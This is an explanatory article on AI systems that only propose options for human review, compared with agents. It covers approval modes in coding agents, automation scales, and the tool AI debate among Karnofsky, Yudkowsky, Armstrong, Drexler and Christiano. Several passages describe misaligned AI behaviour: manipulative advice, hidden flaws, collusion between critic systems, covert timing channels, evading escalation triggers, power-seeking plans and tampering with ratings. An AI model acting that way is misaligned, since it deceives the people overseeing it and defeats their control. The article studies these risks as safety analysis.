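# AI systems that propose options for human review instead of acting

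## How a system that proposes differs from one that acts

A proposal-only system, in the strict sense, is an AI system that gives a person options to consider, such as plans, answers or candidate actions, and cannot carry any of them out. Navigation software, for example, computes a route and shows it to the driver, but the driver steers. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Current coding assistants are agents because they edit files and run commands on a user's machine, though most of them can also stop and ask first.

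In the 1970s, engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles drew up a scale for how to split a decision between a person and a machine, and people still use it. Writers on the risks of very capable AI later asked whether such AI could be useful without any power to act.

### Propose, review, execute

There are three steps between a request and a change in the world. First, the AI system proposes an option set, which is the plans, answers or actions for one decision, along with any explanation of them. A reviewer, usually a person but sometimes a second AI standing in for one, then accepts, rejects or changes the proposal. The third step is execution, which makes the actual change, such as a command running, a payment going out or a nurse giving a drug.

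| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who reviews | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | AI | Person | Person |
| Oracle | AI, by answering questions | Person | Person |
| Agent that asks permission | AI | Person, or an AI check | AI |
| Agent that does not ask | AI | Nobody before execution | AI |

LessWrong, a discussion site on AI and rationality, traces the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that advanced tool AI could make dangerous agents unnecessary. A tool works out the best action and displays it, while an oracle only answers questions. In practice the two differ little, because anyone can ask an oracle "what should I do?" and get the answer a tool would have displayed.

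A tool that only proposes is easy to confuse with an agent that asks permission, because both may show the reviewer identical text. Approving the tool's proposal changes nothing until someone carries it out, whereas approving the agent's is the last human step before the change. The agent's permission step is also only a setting, and if someone switches it off, the same software acts without asking. The tool has no means of acting.

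The manual for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, distinguishes between two settings. The "sandbox mode" determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the "approval policy" determines when it must ask for approval. A proposal-only design is an extreme form of the first kind of limit.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate agency from autonomy along similar lines. Agency, for them, is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to run without its user. An agent that can call nothing but a calculator, and that runs in the background all day, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many powers that keeps stopping to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy. (Confusingly, programmers call those powers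 "tools", so an agent with many tools is about as far from a tool AI as software can get.)

Whether a system proposes or acts does not depend on the model alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes any such system as four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model M, the harness H, the environment E, and the user or institution U that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, stores its passwords and passes on its outputs. Zhu and Cai write, "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Giving the harness a database login can therefore turn a proposal-only system into an agent without any change to the model.

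### One request, three plans

Suppose a retailer's order database has become so slow that customers wait eight seconds to see their past orders. An engineer asks an AI to fix it, and the AI returns three plans.

- The index plan adds an index, a sorted lookup structure that lets the database find one customer's orders without reading the whole table. It takes up disk space and slightly slows the recording of new orders. One command removes it again.
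- The server plan moves the database to a larger machine, which costs money every month and takes the shop offline for an hour.
- The deletion plan erases all orders more than five years old, so that each search has less to read. It is cheap and quick, but the tax office may want those records, and without a backup nobody can bring them back.

The harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) runs from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file counts as 0, while deleting rows from a production database, the live one a business runs on, counts as 7.

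If the AI can only propose plans, the engineer reads the three options, picks one and types the commands herself. If the AI instead has the database login and prefers the deletion plan, what she sees and decides depends on where the software pauses for her review.

Under plan approval, the user accepts or refuses a whole course of action before any of it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan without editing the source. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed automatically, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for changes. She can also rewrite the plan herself in a text editor. In the database case, she would read something like "erase orders older than five years, then measure the speed", and she could ask why an index would not be enough. She would probably not see the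 exact command, so she could miss a mistake in the date. The agent also runs its exploratory commands before she approves the plan, and depending on the session, these may be subject to a permission prompt, an automatic check, or almost no control.

A permission prompt lets a person approve or reject a single action before the agent takes it. The screen shows `DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_date < '2021-12-01'` and the engineer answers yes or no. She can see the date, but nothing on the screen reminds her of alternatives, such as an index, that might have solved the problem. In Claude Code's Manual mode, such prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network, so this one may arrive after thirty harmless ones.

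With review after the fact, she sees the results of actions already taken. Claude Code has a mode for people who would rather look over a batch of file edits afterwards than approve each one. This works well for source code because version-control software keeps the old text. It works badly for the deletion plan, because the rows are gone by the time she reads the report and she can only decide whether to restore a backup, if there is one. Even for files, the mode is not ideal, since it also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without a prompt.

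Without review, she sees a faster website and doesn't learn about the missing orders until an accountant asks for them. Claude Code's nearest equivalent to working without review skips almost all permission checks, though a short list of actions still triggers a prompt.

### Before, after, and on escalation

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, identifies three common patterns for human checks in deployed agents. The first is approval before execution, which covers plan approval and permission prompts. The second is review after execution, before the agent commits its results or continues. The third is escalation, in which the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halts for a person.

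Escalation suits the database case fairly well in principle. The agent would build the index without asking and stop before the deletion, sparing the engineer thirty dull prompts. But this works only if the trigger catches the deletion. If the deletion is inside a script named "cleanup", and the trigger checks only for the word DELETE in the command line, the agent will run the script without telling the engineer.

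OpenAI's Codex has several approval policies that determine when it asks before acting. They include "untrusted", which makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, "on-request", which lets it work freely inside its sandbox and ask when it needs to go further, and "never", which removes the prompts. By default the user answers the prompts, but a separate setting can assign them to a reviewer agent.

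Claude Code has moved further toward acting without human approval. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it still asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its paid plans, citing evidence that people approve nearly every prompt they see. Interactive terminal sessions on all plans now start in this mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, does most of the reviewing, and the person moves from the first kind of gate to the last. The classifier can allow or block an action, and a blocked agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic, the software returns to manual approval.

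### The ten levels of automation

The scale behind much of this vocabulary comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles whose operators worked through cameras and mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were not yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank described intermediate arrangements that would offer some of the same benefit. The table below follows the condensed wording from 2000 that most later authors use, and the right-hand column applies the scale to the slow database.

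| Level | What the machine does | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer works alone |
| **2** | **Offers the full set of alternatives** | It lists every known remedy |
| **3** | **Narrows the set to a few** | It shows the three plans |
| **4** | **Suggests one** | It shows only the deletion plan |
| **5** | **Acts if the person approves** | It erases the records after her yes |
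| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It erases them in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It erases them and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It reports if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and determines itself whether to inform | It may or may not report |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | She has no part in it |

Proposal-only systems occupy levels 2 to 4. At level 5, the machine takes over execution. The numbering doesn't show that this step differs in kind from the one between levels 3 and 4.

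The 1978 list was slightly different. Designing Buildings' *Automation*, a reference page for the construction trade, and GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, both paraphrase it. In their versions, the machine gives options at level 2, also recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may or may not perform. Neither version has a level for narrowing the list of options, although narrowing is common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 data-visualisation systems, and in 20 of them the machine offers a few options instead of the full set.

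Narrowing also complicates the idea that higher levels mean more machine control. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, fetching options is no longer a lesser job than selecting one. They ask who holds the power in that case. Suppose a level 3 system leaves out the index plan. The engineer chooses freely between an expensive server and a deletion, but the machine has settled more of the outcome than a level 5 system that showed her every option earlier and now waits for her approval.

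Johnson and colleagues also point out that the table's original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that most citations omit. A database repair has dozens of steps. One agent can read logs at level 10, choose among plans at level 3 and delete rows at level 5, so calling the whole agent "level 5" would hide most of these differences.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of the problem by dividing the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. In the example, the AI reads the log of recent queries, works out that one search reads forty million rows, ranks the three remedies, and runs a command. A proposal-only system may do all of the first two functions and much of the third, but not the fourth. So even when a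 human carries out the action, the AI may have done much of the thinking, and an engineer who picks a plan based on the AI's account of the logs is relying on it heavily before she has approved anything.

Other authors have abandoned or redrawn the single scale. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) relays an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control and plots the two on separate axes. Feng and colleagues keep a single scale but name its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approver comes fourth, one level from observer. This suggests less control than a place in the middle of a ten-point scale, and is probably closer to the position of someone answering prompts from an agent that did the planning itself.

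### How such systems learn

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process that adjusts them. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually shape the models' behaviour further.

Reinforcement learning is one way to do that. The model tries something, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training changes the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When a task has many steps, the aim is a high total reward, so training can strengthen a step that earns nothing by itself but leads to reward later. The reward covers only what the developers put into it. If they reward a database assistant only for seconds saved per search, the deletion plan scores very well because the reward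 does not count lost tax records.

Many goals are hard to score automatically, and developers then turn to human ratings. In the common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, often by the rule

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

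Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. The first model then goes through reinforcement learning with the predicted score as its reward.

A plan can earn different rewards from measured results and from ratings. A measured result depends on the plan's effect on a real or simulated database, while a rating depends on how the plan looked to a reader who may never have run it, so a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw can earn a high score. Approval-directed agents extend the use of ratings to the choice of each action by taking the action their overseer would rate highest. How a system is trained is also a separate choice from what it can do in use. An AI that can only show plans to an engineer may have learned to write them by running thousands of them on practice databases and being rewarded for those that made searches fast.

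## What keeping execution in human hands prevents, and what it does not

Karnofsky made his case for tool AI in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute was a small group trying to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals, a project it called "Friendly AI". Karnofsky objected that the group assumed such an AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post, reprints this part of his critique in full.

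### Karnofsky's two procedures

He reduces each kind of software to two instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P | Execute A |

For the slow order database, P might be search speed, D the server logs, and A the deletion plan. Both programs would find this plan, but only the agent would run it.

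Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and see another. The software maximises a score when it calculates routes, but it displays the result by simply following instructions, and nothing in the program directs it to make the driver take the route. Karnofsky therefore argues that nothing would lead it to trick her. It may process her request incorrectly and rank a bad route first, but that is an ordinary error. He considers it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything.

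This is also why he separates tools, which he says have no goals of their own, from oracles, which the institute's writings described as agents with goals that people hoped to contain by keeping the agent in a box.

Karnofsky had already discussed the idea by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the institute's worries seriously (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). When Tallinn pressed for details, Karnofsky sent him a sketch of a program. It loops through every possible action, predicts each outcome from a fixed dataset, scores that outcome against the user's goal, and keeps the best action so far. Its last line reports the best action overall. Only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers of the time could not. A programmer would turn the program into an agent by changing the last line to carry out the action instead of reporting it.

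Karnofsky thought advanced AI would probably work like this because nearly all existing software could. He also had an intuition, about which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions as steps separate from acting. Language models have borne out about half of this, since execution sits in the harness, where a developer can leave it out. But a language model has no line of code that holds P, the quantity to be maximized, and if it lists and scores actions internally, nobody can simply print the scores.

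He answered three objections in advance. To the worry that a tool would have to go out and gather data, he replied that it can treat D as fixed and print a suggestion to collect more. People could later drop some of the review steps, once those had proved reliable. To the worry that AI will come from programs that rewrite themselves, he replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. The last objection was that somebody will build agents anyway to get ahead. He thought such a person would ignore safety theory as well, so the remedy was security. (The writer Gwern Branwen later gave this objection an economic form, in which agents win because they are more useful.)

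### What the separation buys

In the database case, the engineer gets four things from a system that cannot run its own plans.

- Nothing happens to the shop's data before she decides. She can ask for forty plans, most of them terrible, and lose only the time it takes to read them.
- She can stop an irreversible act, such as the deletion plan, while stopping it still helps.
- She has a record of the alternatives. Karnofsky's summary step includes the other high-scoring actions, whereas an agent's log may show only what it did.
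- Somebody is answerable for the choice. If the tax office asks about the missing orders, there is a person who chose to erase them and can explain why.

All of this assumes that the calculation itself is harmless. Tallinn asked what would stop an oracle from seizing more and more computing power to answer a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (an open problem about the limits of efficient computation). This is hardly a worry for a route planner with fixed data on fixed hardware. It is more serious for an assistant that runs code and searches the web while it prepares an answer, so its developers need a sandbox to contain the work.

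Keeping execution in human hands also does not prevent the person in control from misusing the AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a "Google Maps" version of a very general AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky worried more about a person using such a system to gain control of the world than about the software doing so on its own.

The separation is also easy to undo. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and carries it out. In his example, the program queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought converting a tool this way was probably easy, but he doubted that a program limited to sending data could do as much as a well-funded person. A modern coding agent works much like Tallinn's master program, usually with some kind of check inside the loop.

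### Whether the summary shows what matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He focused on the summary, the step that Karnofsky had treated as easy.

If a chess computer advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of positions, which no person can read. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a doctor can read every letter of the sequence and still have no idea whether the prediction is right.

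Something therefore has to pick a few facts out of an enormous number, and Yudkowsky argued that picking well requires knowing what people care about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know music is valuable may not mention the loss. It might also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everybody's music. The deletion plan has the same problem. "Frees 400 gigabytes" and "destroys the tax records" can describe the same command, and an engineer who sees only the first may not think to ask about the tax records.

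Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more detailed procedure. The program would compute a plan, print it in readable form, and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on X?" Fixed algorithms that pursue no goal would do the printing and answering, and the program would contain no code to carry out the plan. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and then implement the plan by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good rounds. He pointed out that a raw dump of Google Maps' calculations would mean nothing to him either, yet the map lets him see what the software recommends and roughly why.

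Yudkowsky answered that people who ask about a plan's effects want to hear only about the ones that matter to them, so the same difficulty returns. He also thought Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he expected anyone would struggle to explain its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for explaining them, but neither offered evidence on this.

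The map analogy works best where the user already knows a good deal. A driver recognises the roads, and a bad route wastes ten minutes and soon becomes obvious. Similarly, an engineer can check the index plan by timing a search before and after. The analogy is much weaker for a plan whose harm comes years later or falls outside the reader's expertise. Language models have made the printing step far easier than it looked in 2012, since they can explain a plan in plain English and answer follow-up questions, but their explanations still have to leave some things out.

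In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong concluded that specifying what makes a good summary of a plan requires solving nearly the whole safety problem. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree with the summary, a plan to kill everyone could be summarized as "cure all humans", provided the plan also changes what future people believe. Developers can't solve this by asking people to compare summaries, because those people don't know what the underlying plans would do.

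That last point is too strong for ordinary work. The engineer can run the deletion plan on a copy of the database and compare what disappears with the summary. Developers could train and test a system's summaries on thousands of such cases. Armstrong allowed for training on toy problems, but he objected that this would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity. Those summaries can't be checked by first running the plan on a copy.

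### Advice that aims at its own acceptance

Armstrong also argued that the plans ranked highest would be those that people won't interrupt. If a plan began with a string of obvious murders, the people carrying it out would stop after the second, and a system that predicted this would score the plan low. Some of the plans that score well are good, while others look fine until it is too late to stop them. Plans that bring people back to the AI for more advice would also tend to score higher, since the AI's help makes most plans work better.

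Commenters under the post noted that this depends on what P measures. If the score accounts for how people will react to reading the plan, a plan that wins them over scores higher. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes removing that incentive by scoring advice on what would happen if the client followed it.

Let V be the value of the result if the engineer follows the advice, and p the probability that she does. Suppose ignored advice is worth 0. A system that optimises for results then maximises p × V, while one that optimises for results assuming its advice is followed maximises V alone. The numbers below are invented.

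| Advice | V | p | Score for results | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index plan, described plainly | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Index plan, oversold | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 60 |
| Deletion plan, oversold | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 40 |

Overselling the index plan raises its results score by 24 points, and even the deletion plan, when oversold, gets a higher results score than an honestly described index plan. Overselling does not raise the conditional score, which is highest for the index plan however the system describes it.

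Drexler was clear that this removes only one problem. V still has to be right, and a score that ignored the tax records could rank deletion first in both columns. He also expected competition between developers to favour systems whose advice, whatever its value, appeals to people much as attention-seeking news does now. Experiments have since tested how far a system can steer people's choices through the set of options it presents.

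Records of past decisions can also mislead the system. Suppose the engineer accepts deletion plans only on days when she has a fresh backup. Accepted deletions will then look harmless in the records. A system that learns from those records will rate deletion as safe, and she may trust the rating on a day when she has no backup. To avoid this, the system has to estimate what would happen if she accepted the plan today, rather than what usually happened when she accepted one. Designers also have to ensure that training produces a system that ignores its influence on the reader. One proposal, the Scientist AI, is for a predictor that has no preference about the effects of its answers.

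### Solutions that nobody intended

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tool AI in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that ordinary software is safe as a tool partly because programmers understand the solution they are writing down. But when a system searches for its own solutions, people specify only what counts as success, and a powerful search may meet that specification in a way they never imagined.

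He gave examples from evolutionary algorithms, which generate many designs, keep the best, vary them and repeat. In one experiment, the search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, without a capacitor, which is normally essential. The researchers examined the winning design and at first concluded that it should not work. It worked because the tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial and picking up signals from nearby computers.

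In Karnofsky's defence, nothing bad happened, and the researchers had time to study the strange design on a bench, as a tool should allow. But expert inspection gave the wrong answer. Moving the circuit to another room would have exposed the trick faster than reading the diagram, so the delay before execution is most useful when people use it to test a proposal under changed conditions. Some plans can't be tested this way because their effects appear only at full scale.

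Bostrom also worried that a sufficiently sophisticated search may have to plan how it searches, including what resources to use, so that the "tool" contains something close to an agent. Having humans carry out the final plan doesn't prevent the system from acting while it is still searching for one. Preventing that requires limits on what the computation can reach, the same defence that Tallinn's question called for.

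### Whether the danger is in the plan

In a 2021 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to predict things might understand the world better than people do but lack much of the machinery they use to pursue goals. "Solving intellectual problems" seemed safer to him than "achieving outcomes in the world".

Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever label the programmers put on the task. He compared the two abilities to driving red cars and driving blue cars. A developer may train a system only on red cars, but what it learns will drive a blue one too. In the same way, he expected whatever makes a system very good at science to lie close to whatever would make it good at taking over. His position was that a plan strong enough to solve a really hard problem is dangerous whoever carries it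 out. (He asked readers not to present any single reply as his main argument, because he chose his replies to suit the person he was talking to.)

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, explains the reasoning through a fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Suppose all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring a lot of resources and power, because power helps with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan that ignores them is easier to find than one that respects them. The argument so far involves only a list of plans, with no agent, and the hard part is finding a good plan on the list.

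A reviewer can read the plans and reject the bad ones, but how much this helps depends heavily on what share of the plans are good. Suppose she approves every good plan and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. If half of 1,000 plans are good, she approves 500 good plans and 25 bad ones, so about 95% of the plans she approves are good. If only one in 1,000 is good, she approves that one and about 50 bad ones with the same skill, and an approved plan has only about a 2% chance of being good.

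In the comments on Raemon's post, Ngo answered the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. An argument with the same structure could be made about beating a chess grandmaster, where it plainly fails, since chess programs search through moves and never try to take over anything. He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and solving AI alignment are somewhere in between, and the argument gives no way to tell at what point it starts to hold. Another commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Someone asked in reply why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

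The two men held similar views on mathematics. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that formal theorem-proving was plausibly much easier to do safely. A computer can check a proof, so no person has to read and judge it. He thought science was harder because it involves hypotheses about the real world and experiments that somebody has to plan.

The argument from the space of plans also has a gap, because current systems learn from text that people wrote rather than drawing plans at random from everything that would work. An AI asked to speed up a database suggests an index because thousands of engineers have suggested one. For familiar work, the share of good plans is probably high and human selection is very useful. Human examples give less guidance for problems that nobody has solved, and heavy training on results can move a system further from those examples.

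Even if Yudkowsky is right about plans, human execution still has some value because it is slow and needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may object. It has less value when the plan includes handing control to another program. Some tasks change too quickly for anyone to write out every step ahead of time, so a workable plan for them may be to run software that responds to events. A person can start the software, but the software then chooses the actions.

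### Separate systems for separate jobs

Drexler objected to the assumption behind much of this debate that a single powerful mind does the thinking, planning and acting. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, with some developing new services. His standard example was machine translation. A translation system may draw on very broad knowledge of the world, but it only translates the text it is given.

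He developed the idea in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). People give a goal to several different models, which generate a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use those criticisms to choose one. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and deadlines, while other systems monitor the results. The same very capable model could fill any of these roles.

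For the database, two models might each propose remedies. One critic checks the effect on speed, and another checks record-keeping law and flags the deletion plan. The engineer picks the index. An agent with permission only to create that index does so within the hour, and a separate program measures the result. This arrangement isn't strictly proposal-only, because an AI carries out the change. Drexler keeps the human choice from Karnofsky's tool but replaces human execution with an AI agent that has narrow permissions.

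The critics are useful only if they don't help the proposers to deceive people. Drexler listed conditions that make such collusion easier:

- only a few systems take part
- they have similar histories and objectives
- the scheme survives even if some of them refuse to join
- they meet repeatedly and can see each other's actions
- all of them know that these conditions hold

He proposed that developers use many different systems, give each one only the information it needs, reward critics for finding faults, and start every problem with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier ones. Any one critic can then spoil a deception. He concluded that collusion would be fragile and easy to prevent, even among superintelligent systems. Such systems might guess that others like them exist, but they would also guess that some of those others are adversaries and judges.

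Extra critics catch more flaws only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five critics notices a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it 40% of the time, even without colluding, in which case the other four add nothing. Extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each independently objects to 10% of good plans, at least one of the five objects to 41% of them.

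Drexler's conditions are practical, but developers do not always meet them. Using one company's model in several roles is cheaper than maintaining five unrelated models, and agents that keep notes between sessions do not make the isolated, memory-free decisions he described.

Drexler also assumed that tasks have bounds. He argued that a system with a limited job and a deadline gains nothing from acquiring power, and that training can penalise the wasted effort. This seems right for translating a sentence or adding an index, but jobs like "make the company more profitable" have no natural end. Drexler's answer was that people can break large goals into bounded pieces, as they already do in engineering. But some component has to divide up the goal, and if it must understand the whole problem and plan across all the pieces, most of the original worry applies to that component. Drexler would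 have it propose several breakdowns for critics and people to examine. This is the same approach as Karnofsky's tool, and it also depends on good summaries.

He was more optimistic than most that people would keep making the important choices. AI control has a real speed advantage in missile guidance or financial trading, but people usually have time to think about strategic decisions, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

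### Limiting an oracle to a few bits

Another approach restricts how much the system can say. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and a co-author described a "low-bandwidth oracle" that can only pick from a short list of answers people wrote in advance. It can't add an explanation, a warning or a persuasive remark.

In information theory, a choice among N options fixed in advance conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A choice among four options conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Fifty such choices convey at most 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, which is about a dozen characters of ordinary text and far too little for a working program or a manipulative argument.

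The system reaches this limit only if all four answers are equally likely. If it picks the index plan 97% of the time and each of the three others 1% of the time, an answer conveys about 0.24 bits on average, and fifty answers convey about 12 bits.

If the AI may also decline to answer, it has five options instead of four, and its answer can carry 2.3 bits instead of 2. If it also controls when the answer appears, and an observer can tell apart sixty different seconds, the timing can carry another log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits, almost three times as much as a choice among four options. So the designers also have to fix when the answer appears.

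A choice that conveys only a few bits can still do harm. One bit is enough to select "delete the records" over "keep the records". The protection comes from the people who wrote the list of options, and it works if they would be content with any option on it.

The limit fails once the system writes the options, and it weakens greatly even if the system only selects them from an approved list. Suppose people approve a catalogue of 1,000 remedies and the AI picks four to show, in any order. There are 1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 possible displays, nearly a trillion, so one display can convey about 40 bits. Three decisions can then convey more than the 100 bits that took fifty decisions before.

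Requiring a system to propose options does little to limit how much information it can send if the options are free text. A 2,000-character plan using only 26 letters and a space can take 27²⁰⁰⁰ forms, which allows about 9,500 bits, so four such plans allow about 38,000. Ordinary English is repetitive and carries much less, perhaps one bit per character, but the four plans would still carry about 8,000 bits. The reviewer sends back only 2 bits when she picks one, and by then she has read everything the system wrote. If the plan she picks includes a script, she will also run it.

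To keep the limit, people would have to write the options themselves. They can do this only when they already know the candidates, as the engineer does if she is deciding between an index and a larger server, so it wouldn't work for a cure that nobody has thought of.

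## Training a system on approval of its actions instead of on results

Restricting a system's outputs does not change which outputs its training encourages. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later helped develop methods for training AI on human ratings, suggested that a system choose actions by how highly its overseer would rate them instead of by the results it expects.

### Christiano's rule

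Let a be an action, o an outcome, and U(o) the score that the designers' goal gives that outcome. A goal-directed agent and an approval-directed agent then choose a as follows:

goal-directed: maximise Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

approval-directed: maximise V(a), the rating the overseer would be expected to give a on reflection

Christiano uses "on reflection" in a fairly modest sense, imagining that the overseer understands the situation and has a few hours to answer the question "how good is this action, from 0 to 1?" The agent predicts her answer, so nobody has to ask her each time.

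In the database case, suppose again that the designers' goal counts only search speed. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Result score U | Engineer's rating V |
|---|---|---|
| Add the index | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Delete the old orders | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Change an obscure memory setting | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The goal-directed agent changes the memory setting, which is an excellent fix. If that option is missing, it deletes the orders. The approval-directed agent adds the index in both cases. It doesn't delete the orders because the engineer would think of the tax records within a few hours, even though nobody had written them into a goal. It also misses the best fix because she doesn't understand it.

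An approval-directed agent may act, so it is not a proposal-only system. With the database login, it would build the index without showing anyone a plan. In both kinds of system, an action is judged before anyone knows its results. The agent can also stop and ask the engineer first, if she would rate that action highest.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much better or worse each action is, as well as which is best. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a crossing that ends in collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating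 of 0.99, but the detour's is now 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

Small systems trained on approval are easy to build. Christiano had recently written a function that used a crude rule to pick one of two optimisation methods. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred, trained a model to predict his labels, and had it request more labels when needed.

### His reasons and his worries

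An approval-directed agent relies on its overseer's foresight. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano accepted this limit and hoped to raise it gradually by pairing simple agents with simple overseers and then strengthening both. He later proposed doing this through iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of the current AI to answer questions that neither could answer alone. A faster AI is then trained to reproduce the team's answers, and the cycle repeats.

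He also expected mistakes to be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since a correction would stop it from achieving that goal. If an approval-directed agent blocked a correction, the overseer would rate that action too, presumably badly. The agent will search for flaws in its own design if she approves of doing so. If she is apathetic and rates superficially, the agent should do its job superficially, which she would soon notice.

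That last claim seems too optimistic. If the engineer rates the deletion plan after reading only the line "frees 400 gigabytes", the agent deletes the records. The argument is stronger for resistance to correction, because even a lazy overseer knows that she doesn't want to lose control.

Christiano listed three main concerns.

- Long reflection may change the person. Someone who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world, or decide that she was living in a simulation. He considered a few hours at a desk much safer.
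- The designers may specify the wrong overseer. That overseer would have reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to the real one, so the mistake would conceal itself. He thought this unlikely, but less so when the agent has to learn from examples who its overseer is.
- The agent may predict approval badly. He expected it to end up inert rather than hostile.

He also saw that the part of the agent that predicts ratings might pursue its own goal, such as predicting accurately. He proposed making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of it. He acknowledged that the agent can't choose every calculation this way, because working out whether the overseer would approve also takes calculation.

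### When the agent can alter its own ratings

Training on approval assumes that ratings reach the learner intact. In practice, ratings can be affected by a web form, a log file or the rater's mood, and an agent that can act may be able to change any of these. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, DeepMind, 2020) analyzes when an agent gains from changing them.

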